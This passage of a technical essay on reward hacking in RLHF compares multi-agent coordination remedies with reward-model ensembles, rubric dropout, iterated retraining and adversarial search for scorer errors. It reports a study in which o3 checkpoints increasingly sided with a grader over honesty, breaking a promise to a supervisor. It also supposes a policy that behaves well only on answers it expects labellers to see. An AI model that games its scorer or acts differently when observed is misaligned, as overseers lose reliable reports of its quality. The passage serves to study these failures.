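|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (three models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The Llama-based reward models were better at choosing among finished answers, but training on them barely improved the policy. The mismatch doesn't have to be large to matter, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same base model.

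The experiment doesn't establish why this happens, but theory shows that accuracy alone isn't enough. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-$n$ sampling, yet can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to vary among the policy's own answers. If they are all nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect.

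A developer can therefore train with a reward model that matches the policy and check the result with one that doesn't. This check is also useful because a matched reward model may score the policy's answers slightly too high. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. So a somewhat lower score from an unrelated reward model could reflect the absence of this bias rather than exploitation.

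Unrelated reward models can be hard to find, because models from different developers may share the same pretraining. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 entries on the original RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models.

### How different must a replacement be?

Changing a coordination partner's code seems to matter no more than changing its random seed. Wolski and colleagues found this with agents that play the cooperative game Yokai. They trained all the agents with Other-Play but varied details of the code such as the network type, number of layers, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. The 95% confidence interval for the average cross-play score was 4.61 to 5.17 between seeds of one variant and 4.75 to 4.94 between variants, so the test could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point.

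The kind of change did matter in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where the score fell about twice as far with a new pretraining seed as with a new fine-tuning seed. Other-Play may explain part of the contrast between the studies, because it is designed to remove the arbitrary choices that make separate runs incompatible, while the usual way of fitting reward models does nothing to make them agree about unfamiliar answers. The studies also changed different things, since Wolski and colleagues' agents had no pretraining to share.

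How different a replacement partner must be depends on whom the agent will play with. If it will play with agents that other teams trained with the same method, partners trained from new seeds may be enough, as they seem to be for Other-Play in Yokai. If it will play with people, it should be tested with people, because Hu and colleagues' Hanabi results show that an agent can do well with partners trained from other seeds and still do badly with humans.

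For a reward model, no such group of future scorers sets the standard. The replacement has to lack the particular error that the policy exploits, and developers usually don't know what that error is. It may come from pretraining, the comparisons, the people who made them or the rubric, and a replacement that shares the source will probably share the error. Changing all of these at once would catch more errors but make a lower score harder to interpret. It is more informative to change one source at a time, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with pretraining and Mahmoud and colleagues did with the rubric.

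Some errors would survive any such change, because the answer alone doesn't contain the information needed to detect them. Bai and colleagues' workers, for example, preferred answers with broken links. A different reward model that only read the text might have scored those answers lower, but finding out whether the links worked would have required opening them.

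## Which remedies for private conventions work on reward models?

### Many partners

The most direct way to keep an agent from depending on one partner is to train it with many. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) do this with Fictitious Co-Play, the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first train 32 agents by self-play, varying only the random seed, and save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. Different seeds lead to different conventions, and the earlier copies are less skilled. They then freeze these 96 partners, so that a new agent has to adapt to them, and train the new agent to earn as much reward as it can with the whole pool.

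Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work in one kitchen and share a reward for each soup they deliver. In an online study with 114 participants, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and people preferred them as partners. These agents also did better than agents trained with an imitation of human play, although their own training used no human data.

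Much of the benefit came from training with the unskilled partners. The new agents and a computer stand-in for a human player together delivered 10.6 soups per game. When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained copies from the training pool, the figure fell to 4.7. Varying the training partners' network design instead of their skill raised it only to 7.0.

A likely explanation comes from Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten Overcooked agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play in which each game began from a situation that had come up when agents from different runs played together. No agent practised with an agent from another run, so none could learn another run's conventions. Yet the second method cut the gap between self-play and cross-play scores from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another. Many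 failures in Overcooked therefore come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. For example, a human player can stall some of these agents by leaving plates on several counters. Training with a pool of partners with mixed skills would also expose an agent to plates in odd places.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens that do require conventions, because one cook knows something the other doesn't, such as which recipe to make. In these kitchens, self-play agents averaged roughly 145 to 194 points with their own partners. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged between 1 and 46 in cross-play, the best of the four methods in four kitchens and the worst in the other two. They used a fairly small pool of agents and note that a larger one might help. The test may also have put the method at a disadvantage, because it paired Fictitious Co-Play agents with each other when all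 of them had trained to follow self-play agents.

### Averaging over partners and over scorers

For reward models, the nearest counterpart to a pool of partners is an ensemble that averages several scores. The earlier examples show that averaging over partners does something different from averaging scores. In one, three self-play partners have each settled on a different lever worth 1 point, and a fourth lever is worth 0.9 points if both players pull it. In the other, three reward models all correctly score answer A at 6, but each gives an 8 to a different B answer that is worth only 3.

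| Learner's choice | With partner or scorer 1 | With partner or scorer 2 | With partner or scorer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Lever 4 (pays 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer B1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4.67 |

Levers 2 and 3 also average 0.33, and B2 and B3 also average 4.67. A policy trained on the average score learns to give A, the best answer, but an agent trained with the three partners learns to pull one of the first three levers instead of the lever that two strangers could safely coordinate on.

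The 8 is a mistaken estimate of a 3, and averaging it with two correct scores reduces the error. The zeros beside lever 4 are correct, because none of these partners pulls that lever. It would become a good choice only if the partner's action changed as well, and averaging over frozen partners doesn't change their actions. The average correctly picks the best action against this pool, but that differs from the best convention for strangers to adopt.

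Before settling on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents in Hanabi, but cross-play scores stayed low. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because the same approach has to fail in the lever game.

In a longer game, training with a pool also rewards an agent for recognising its partner and following it. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds, and each player sees the other's choice after every round. An agent that always pulls lever 1 averages 3.3 points with the three partners. An agent that copies its partner's previous choice averages 9.3, because it can miss only in the first round. But a policy that trains on an average score has no individual scorer to recognise.

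### How far ensembles help

Early work on reward model ensembles had mixed results. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained several reward models and used the disagreement among them to decide which comparisons to collect next. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this worked no better than choosing at random. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger had more success in 2023 with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites their paper as evidence that ensembles can effectively reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues soon qualified that finding, as their ensembles all learned to favour lists.

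*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy's scores are close enough to the gold reward on the starting model's answers, the improvement from training on the proxy carries over to the gold reward. Averaging several scorers helps because it brings the proxy closer to the gold reward, by an amount that depends on how correlated the scorers' errors are. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of independent scorers that would reduce error as much as the group does. Four scorers with independent errors therefore have half the typical error of one. At the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured, five scorers reduce the error to 61% of a single scorer's, and no number of scorers can reduce it below 46%.

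Even this is optimistic, because it describes errors on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training moves towards the answers that score best. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* uses correlations of this kind to determine when averaging helps, but doesn't treat them as a complete model of a policy that searches for weaknesses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of such a search. It trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution, and it didn't use the known answers. The evaluators were the Qwen model itself and three models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

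Three of these evaluators came from other developers, so the ensemble was more varied than one whose members differ only in random seed. Its members still shared errors, as did the three reward models that all gave 9 to the nearly worthless answer S.

Ensembles also take more compute to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less. Some put several small scoring layers on top of one shared network, some give each member its own small set of adjustments to a shared network, and some average the parameters of several reward models into one. But members that share a network also share its pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when pretraining differs. Sharing a network may therefore reduce the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

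### Relabelling the game

Other-Play, which removes the arbitrary choices that make separate runs incompatible, relies on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry $\phi$ is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping the names of two full-value levers is a symmetry, but swapping a full-value lever with the 0.9 lever isn't. If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, the objective is

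$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

The learner plays with a copy of its teammate's policy that has been randomly relabelled. In the game with four levers, a pair that has agreed on lever 1 matches only a third of the time and averages 0.33, because the relabelling sends the partner to lever 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If the pair agrees on the fourth lever, it earns 0.9 every time, because no symmetry maps that lever to another.

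The pool of frozen partners also gave lever 1 an average of 0.33, but it gave the fourth lever 0. Other-Play gives the fourth lever 0.9 because both policies are still learning, so the partner can switch to that lever together with the learner.

Hu and colleagues prove that this objective measures how well strangers would do. The proof has two steps. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so $J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))$ equals $J(\phi'(\pi_1),\phi'(\phi(\pi_2)))$ for any symmetry $\phi'$. And if $\phi$ is a random symmetry, then applying $\phi'$ after it gives another random symmetry, independent of $\phi'$. Together these give

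$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi_1),\phi_2(\pi_2))\big].$$

On the right, each player breaks the ties independently, as two agents from separate training runs would. A designer working alone can therefore maximise the score two agents get when they first meet. This guarantee holds if the other designer also uses Other-Play and both know the game's symmetries. Neither could then do better by switching to another training method.

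In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five card colours. During training each player sees the cards in its own random colouring, so a rule such as "a red hint means discard your first card" stops working because the partner may see the red hint as a blue one. Hu and colleagues combined Other-Play with two self-play methods, one of which also trained the agent to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard.

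| Training method | Score with own partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play improved cross-play while barely lowering the score with the agent's own partner. But card prediction alone improved cross-play even more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally reveal, which every player can work out without a private code.

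The gains extended to human partners. The 20 board game players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent, and the share of games in which they lost all three lives fell from 85% to 45%. For each deck, one person played with the self-play agent and another with the Other-Play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

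A convention that treats all colours alike can survive the relabelling. For example, one agent trained with Other-Play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Games also differ in how easily a designer can list their symmetries. In OvercookedV2, the symmetries depend on the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues let Other-Play permute the recipe's ingredients, which improved cross-play in all six kitchens, but cross-play scores remained far below those of agents with their own partners.

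### Changes that shouldn't affect a score

To apply the same idea to a scorer, a developer needs changes to a text that leave its quality unchanged. A few changes do this exactly. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't affect which is better, and renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't affect what the program computes. The changes that policies actually exploit, such as greater length, more lists and a more confident tone, are harder to use because they can affect quality. Adding a list, for example, can improve a recipe but would make a letter of condolence worse.

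If a developer does trust a set $\Phi$ of harmless changes, the simplest way to use it is to average the score over all versions of an answer:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[r(x,\phi(y))\big]$$

Suppose $\Phi$ consists of writing an answer as plain text or as a list, and the reward model gives the plain version 6 and the list 8. Averaged over $\Phi$, both versions score 7, so the policy gains nothing by adding lists.

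Developers can also build the reward model to ignore a feature. Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with ODIN, which separates the part of a score that reflects length from the rest. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists ODIN and ensembles among the remedies that change the reward model.

Such a remedy can correct an error that every reward model makes. If all three reward models give answer S a 9 because it is long, a fourth will probably do the same, but making all of them ignore length could lower the score. Someone must first suspect that length is causing the error. A wrong guess also does harm, because a reward model that ignores length can't reward an answer for being usefully thorough.

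Other-Play's central idea carries over to reward models in form, but a developer can seldom be as sure of the symmetries. In Hanabi, a designer can check a proposed symmetry against the rules. To check whether a longer version of an answer is no better than a shorter one, someone has to judge the quality of both, and the developer lacked a reliable way to do that to begin with.

### A rubric that changes at every step

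Developers can also vary a single scorer. Yang and colleagues observe that a fixed rubric gives a policy a fixed target. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary earns credit every time. Their remedy, published in August 2026, is to remove a random share $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. Evaluation still uses the whole rubric.

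The training method, GRPO, samples 16 answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All 16 face the same shortened rubric, since otherwise their scores wouldn't be comparable. Let $\ell_k$ be the number of points that criterion $k$ contributes to an answer's lead over the group. If each criterion disappears independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead has

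$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If $f$ is one half, both lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0 at each step, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. The learning signal is therefore noisier for the first answer, which may slow the policy's progress towards exploiting that single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

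They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much to grade every training answer, so they used its score only as the gold reward.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter models' peak gold scores and their averages over steps 400 to 600.

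| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak in medicine, but it slowed the decline in both subjects. The largest late gain was 7 points, in science. Answers also kept more of their substance with dropout. Without it, every science answer ran to the length limit by the end of training, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

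Dropout did not prevent most of the decline in science. By step 600, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 18.0 or 16.4 points with it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above any late average in the table, but a developer needs the expensive judge to find the peak.

The formula suggests one reason why so much of the decline remained. On average, dropout multiplies every answer's lead by the same factor, so the answers that score best under the full rubric still score best. Rubric Dropout mainly changes how quickly the policy learns different ways of scoring well, whereas Other-Play's randomisation changes which policy is best, from choosing a full-value lever to choosing the 0.9 lever. The same judge also applies every shortened rubric, so its mistakes persist.

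Removing too many criteria can lower the score. With 60% dropout, the late medical score was 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, and this did worse still, at 27.0.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the remedy. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, removing each criterion independently with probability one half eliminates the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. This raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject.

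Some of these differences are no larger than chance variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, but they repeated 50% dropout in medicine with the 4-billion-parameter model. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains of 6 and 7 points in science are therefore more convincing than those of 1 to 3 points in medicine.

### Staying close to people

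Another way to prepare an agent to work with people is to fit a policy to recorded human play and train the agent with that policy as its partner. Strouse and colleagues used five recorded games per kitchen. They fitted the training partner to half of the data and fitted a stand-in for human players, used to test the agents, to the other half. When paired with the stand-in, agents trained this way did better than self-play agents, but agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did better than both. The method assumes that the imitation behaves as people do, and a few games may be too little data for that.

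A smaller amount of human data is enough to choose a convention. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work that used a few observations of a group to steer self-play towards the group's existing convention. Suppose that 50% of people pull lever 1, 30% pull lever 2 and 20% pull lever 3. If both self-play agents start from these frequencies, lever 1 has the highest expected reward at first, 0.5, so both agents move to it. The trained agent then averages 0.5 with a random person, compared with 0.33 for agents that settle on one of the three levers at random. Using the human data doesn't lower the pair's own score, because matching on lever 1 gives the same reward as matching on either of the others.

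For language models, the KL penalty plays a similar part by keeping the policy near a reference that learned largely from human writing. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the penalty can greatly reduce reward hacking, but it also restricts what the policy can learn. Suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer worth 3 in 89% of cases, answer A (worth 6) in 10%, and answer S in 1%. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives S, which is worth 2, a 9. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

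| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of answer A | Share of answer S | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 1% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 29% | 13% | 3.74 |
| 1 | 29% | 58% | 3.29 |

Training helps when the penalty's weight is 2. Halving the weight makes A no more common, but it makes S common enough to cancel the whole gain. The penalty depends only on how probable an answer was under the reference, so it doesn't separate rare good answers from rare bad ones.

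In the lever game, by contrast, human behaviour supplied the missing information about which of several equally good levers other people choose. The simulated drivers described earlier, who practised with a penalty for departing from human-like driving, may have benefited in the same way. Human text can likewise help a language model choose between two equally good ways of writing. But it doesn't show whether an unusual answer deserves its high score, so keeping the language model close to human text limits the damage from a reward model's error without correcting it.

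### Could variety teach a policy to please any scorer?

Training with many partners rewards an agent for working out whom it is playing with and adjusting to them, which is what the designers want in a cooperative game. But a language model that did the same with scorers would work out what each one rewards and produce that, whether or not it helped the user.

Whether varied scorers encourage this depends on whether the policy can tell them apart. In the earlier example, three reward models each give an 8 to a different B answer. If training averages their scores, or picks one model at random without indicating which, A earns 6 on average and each B answer earns 4.67, so the policy learns to give A. But if the prompt reveals the scorer, perhaps because one handles medical questions, another law and another cookery, the policy can give B1 to the first, B2 to the second and B3 to the third.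 It then earns 8 every time, while users get answers worth 3.

In the repeated lever game, recognising the partner raised the team's score from 3.3 to 9.3, and that gain was real. Recognising the scorer raises the policy's score from 6 to 8 but halves the value of its answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to detect such behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that follows the grader acts identically to one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, they train two copies of a model further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The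 other set reverses these preferences. The researchers used documents rather than a plain statement in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

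| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In 14 coding tests that contrasted preferences about programming style, the models also sided with the grader more over time. Their choices between two parties that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

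Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They expect that more varied training won't solve the problem on its own, because following the grader scores well in many settings, and a model that does it skilfully gets as much reward as one that does what its developers intended.

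*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, goes further and proposes that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose, for example, that a training run divides 1,000 updates equally among 10 tasks, each with its own shortcut. Each shortcut is reinforced by 100 updates, while a habit of working out what the scorer rewards could be reinforced by all 1,000. With 100 tasks, each shortcut is reinforced by only 10 updates, but the general habit could still be reinforced by all 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

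Whether a habit spreads depends on how strongly it correlates with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, which the paper replaces with reward. In an artificial task, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common if it tended to accompany high-quality answers and less common if it accompanied poor ones. A trait that no answer displayed couldn't spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

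By this reasoning, some kinds of scorer variety are riskier than others. If the policy can't tell which scorer is in use, guessing its identity brings no extra reward, so training doesn't favour guessing. This applies to an averaged ensemble, and to Rubric Dropout if the policy never sees which criteria remain. The policy can still learn what all the scorers have in common, including their shared errors. If each kind of task has its own recognisable scorer, as in much of the training of current models, recognising the scorer does bring extra reward.

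The o3 results fit this account but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later versions from one run, not runs with different numbers of scorers. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the hidden average of several scorers and another on the same scorers with visible labels, then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to both. Cross-scoring couldn't replace that method here, because a policy that had learned to tailor its outputs to any scorer it recognised would get high scores from all of them.

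## What changes when the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs?

As a policy trains, it starts to write answers unlike those its reward model learned from, so the scores become less reliable. Many developers therefore repeatedly collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again. The reward model then changes in response to the policy, much as a partner does in self-play.

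Whether retraining makes the reward model a partner depends on where the new labels come from. People or another outside source can supply them, or the policy can label its own outputs.

| Case | What the scorer optimises | Is an equilibrium defined? | Can a private convention form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer | Nothing during training | No, only a best policy for that scorer | No |
| Scorer refitted to outside labels | Accuracy on those labels | Yes, between policy and reward model | No, but separate runs can get stuck in different places |
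| Labels from the model itself | Agreement with the model's own votes or grades | Yes, often many | Yes |

Suppose the reward model scores answer S at 9, but S is worth only 2. A fixed reward model will keep scoring it at 9. If the reward model is retrained on outside labels that rate S at 2, it can reduce its error by lowering the score, whatever the policy does. The reward model and policy are therefore not in equilibrium, unlike two lever players who have agreed on a lever. But if the labels come from the reward model itself and also rate S at 9, retraining gives it no reason to change the score, and the agreement can last.

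### Four rounds of outside labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much retraining helps by training a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers, and a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from the labels.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the proxy's scores were much closer to the gold ones. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

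Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from its original version each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged. The experiment leaves out mistakes that human labellers might repeat in every round, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

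### A policy that anticipates retraining

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (May 2026) model iterative RLHF as a Stackelberg game, with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. They work out how a policy would behave if its training took the next reward model into account.

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. For each $\theta$, let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that best fits the labels on that policy's answers. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the average score minus the KL penalty, the leader maximises $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. Its gradient, the direction in which $F$ rises fastest, has two terms:

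$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{effect on the next reward model}}$$

The usual term treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, accounts for the policy's indirect effect on its own future score. A change in the policy changes the answers that people label, which changes the next reward model and therefore the score. Standard training in rounds leaves this term out.

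Including it has the same effect as training the policy on a different reward, the effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The influence $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if answer $y$ gets slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ shows which parameter changes would raise the policy's average score. Their product is therefore how much that extra weight would raise or lower the average score after retraining.

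Suppose a reward model is too crude to distinguish answer A, worth 6, from answer S, worth 2, so it gives both the same score. The policy produces the two answers equally often, so the best-fitting score is 4. The reward model correctly gives an ordinary answer a score of 3.

| Answer | True value | Score after retraining | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | +2 | 6 |
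| S | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Standard training doesn't favour A over S, because both score 4. But giving A more often would raise their shared score at the next refit, and the effective reward includes this increase. The effective reward matches the true values exactly because a least-squares fit with a constant term makes the average score of the policy's answers equal to their average true value. Maximising the score after retraining is therefore the same as maximising true value, apart from the KL penalty. "True value" here means the value labellers assign, so if they overrate confident mistakes, the effective reward for those mistakes will also be too high.

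### How retraining can reinforce a blind spot

Without the steering term, training can get stuck even though the reward model gives the correct score to every answer it receives. Suppose answers differ only in their level of detail $z$, and their true value is $10\,e^{-0.3(z-3)^2}$, which peaks at 10 when $z=3$. The reward model is linear, $r=wz$, and training penalizes the policy by $0.1z^2$ for departing from its reference.

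If both sides adjust in small steps, the policy settles at a detail level of about 4.7, where answers are worth only 4.4. The reward model scores these answers correctly, but it fits a straight line that predicts higher scores for more detail, and only the penalty keeps the policy from adding more. All the new labels are for answers at this level of detail, so the reward model can't learn from them that less detail would be worth more. A policy that accounted for retraining would settle at 2.9, where answers are worth almost 10.

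Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for linear reward models with many features. Standard training moves the policy along a single direction, set by the reward model's initial parameters, and overshoots the best point on that line. The labels then never cover the other directions, a failure the paper calls alignment collapse. Runs with different initial parameters can produce different policies, but these aren't conventions, because the overly detailed answer is worth 4.4 to its reader whichever reward model the policy trained with.

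If a reward model could fit every label exactly, it would have no error on any answer, and the steering term would be zero. The problem should therefore be worst when the reward model is too simple for the task.

### The proposed penalty

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization, which adds an estimate of the missing term to the policy's reward. The exact term requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, so they simplify it. For a reward model fitted by squared error, the correction is

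$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $U$ is the true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength. It lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones, especially if their scores are sensitive to the reward model's parameters.

Developers don't know $U$. If they did, they could train on it directly. A second version therefore estimates the error from the change in score between two successive reward models, since an answer whose score has just fallen was probably overrated before.

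In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural network as the reward model, standard training improved at first, then drifted away from the best action. Adding the penalty brought training close to that action, but this version of the penalty used the true values. A wider network largely removed the failure without any penalty, and keeping all past data also brought standard training close to the best action. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping old labels helped.

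The language model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the answers the trained policies gave to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions.

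| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with known preferences vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Penalty from successive reward models vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Known preferences vs successive reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result overstates the value of foresight because that penalty used the frozen model's preferences on all eight candidates, while standard training used them only to refit the reward model. The 54.6% result is fairer, but it is a small gain (one-sided p = 0.03) from one training run per method.

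The frozen model's preferences also depended on the probability it assigned to each answer. A policy that followed those preferences closely would tend to stay near the original model, which may explain some of the gain. The comparisons didn't include the untrained model, which would have helped settle this.

### Who leads?

Chakraborty and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues, reverse the roles, so that the reward model leads and the policy follows. The leader's training accounts for how the follower will respond, so the correction for retraining goes into the policy's reward when the policy leads and into fitting the reward model when the reward model leads.

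Which model leads also affects the pace of updates and the choice of data. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) presents an algorithm for each case. When the policy leads, the reward model trains almost to convergence on the current policy's data before the policy takes a few steps. When the reward model leads, it changes conservatively and trains on the whole history of the policy's behaviour. In ordinary training in rounds, neither model's update accounts for how the other will respond, so calling one the leader makes a practical difference only when someone adds this to the training.

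A policy with foresight can also exploit the learning process. In an experiment in *Oracles & Followers* (2022), a leader in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rewarded cooperation while the follower was learning, so the follower learned to cooperate. The leader then defected every time in the actual game. A policy that could recognise which answers would go to labellers might similarly give good answers in those cases and worse ones otherwise. The effective reward doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the labelled answers are typical of the policy.

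### Searching for errors on purpose

Developers don't have to wait for a policy to come across the reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to find them. If an answer scores above a threshold with the target reward model, $r_1$, the attacking policy earns

$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y),$$

where $r_2$ is a second reward model and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. This favours answers that only the target scores highly. With $\lambda=2$, an answer that the target scores at 8 and the other reward model at 3 earns 2 points, while one that both score at 9 earns −9.

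The attack worked on three of the best reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed the target's mistake in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks rarely worked on reward models other than their target, so the errors were largely specific to one model, and cross-scoring can reveal errors of this kind.

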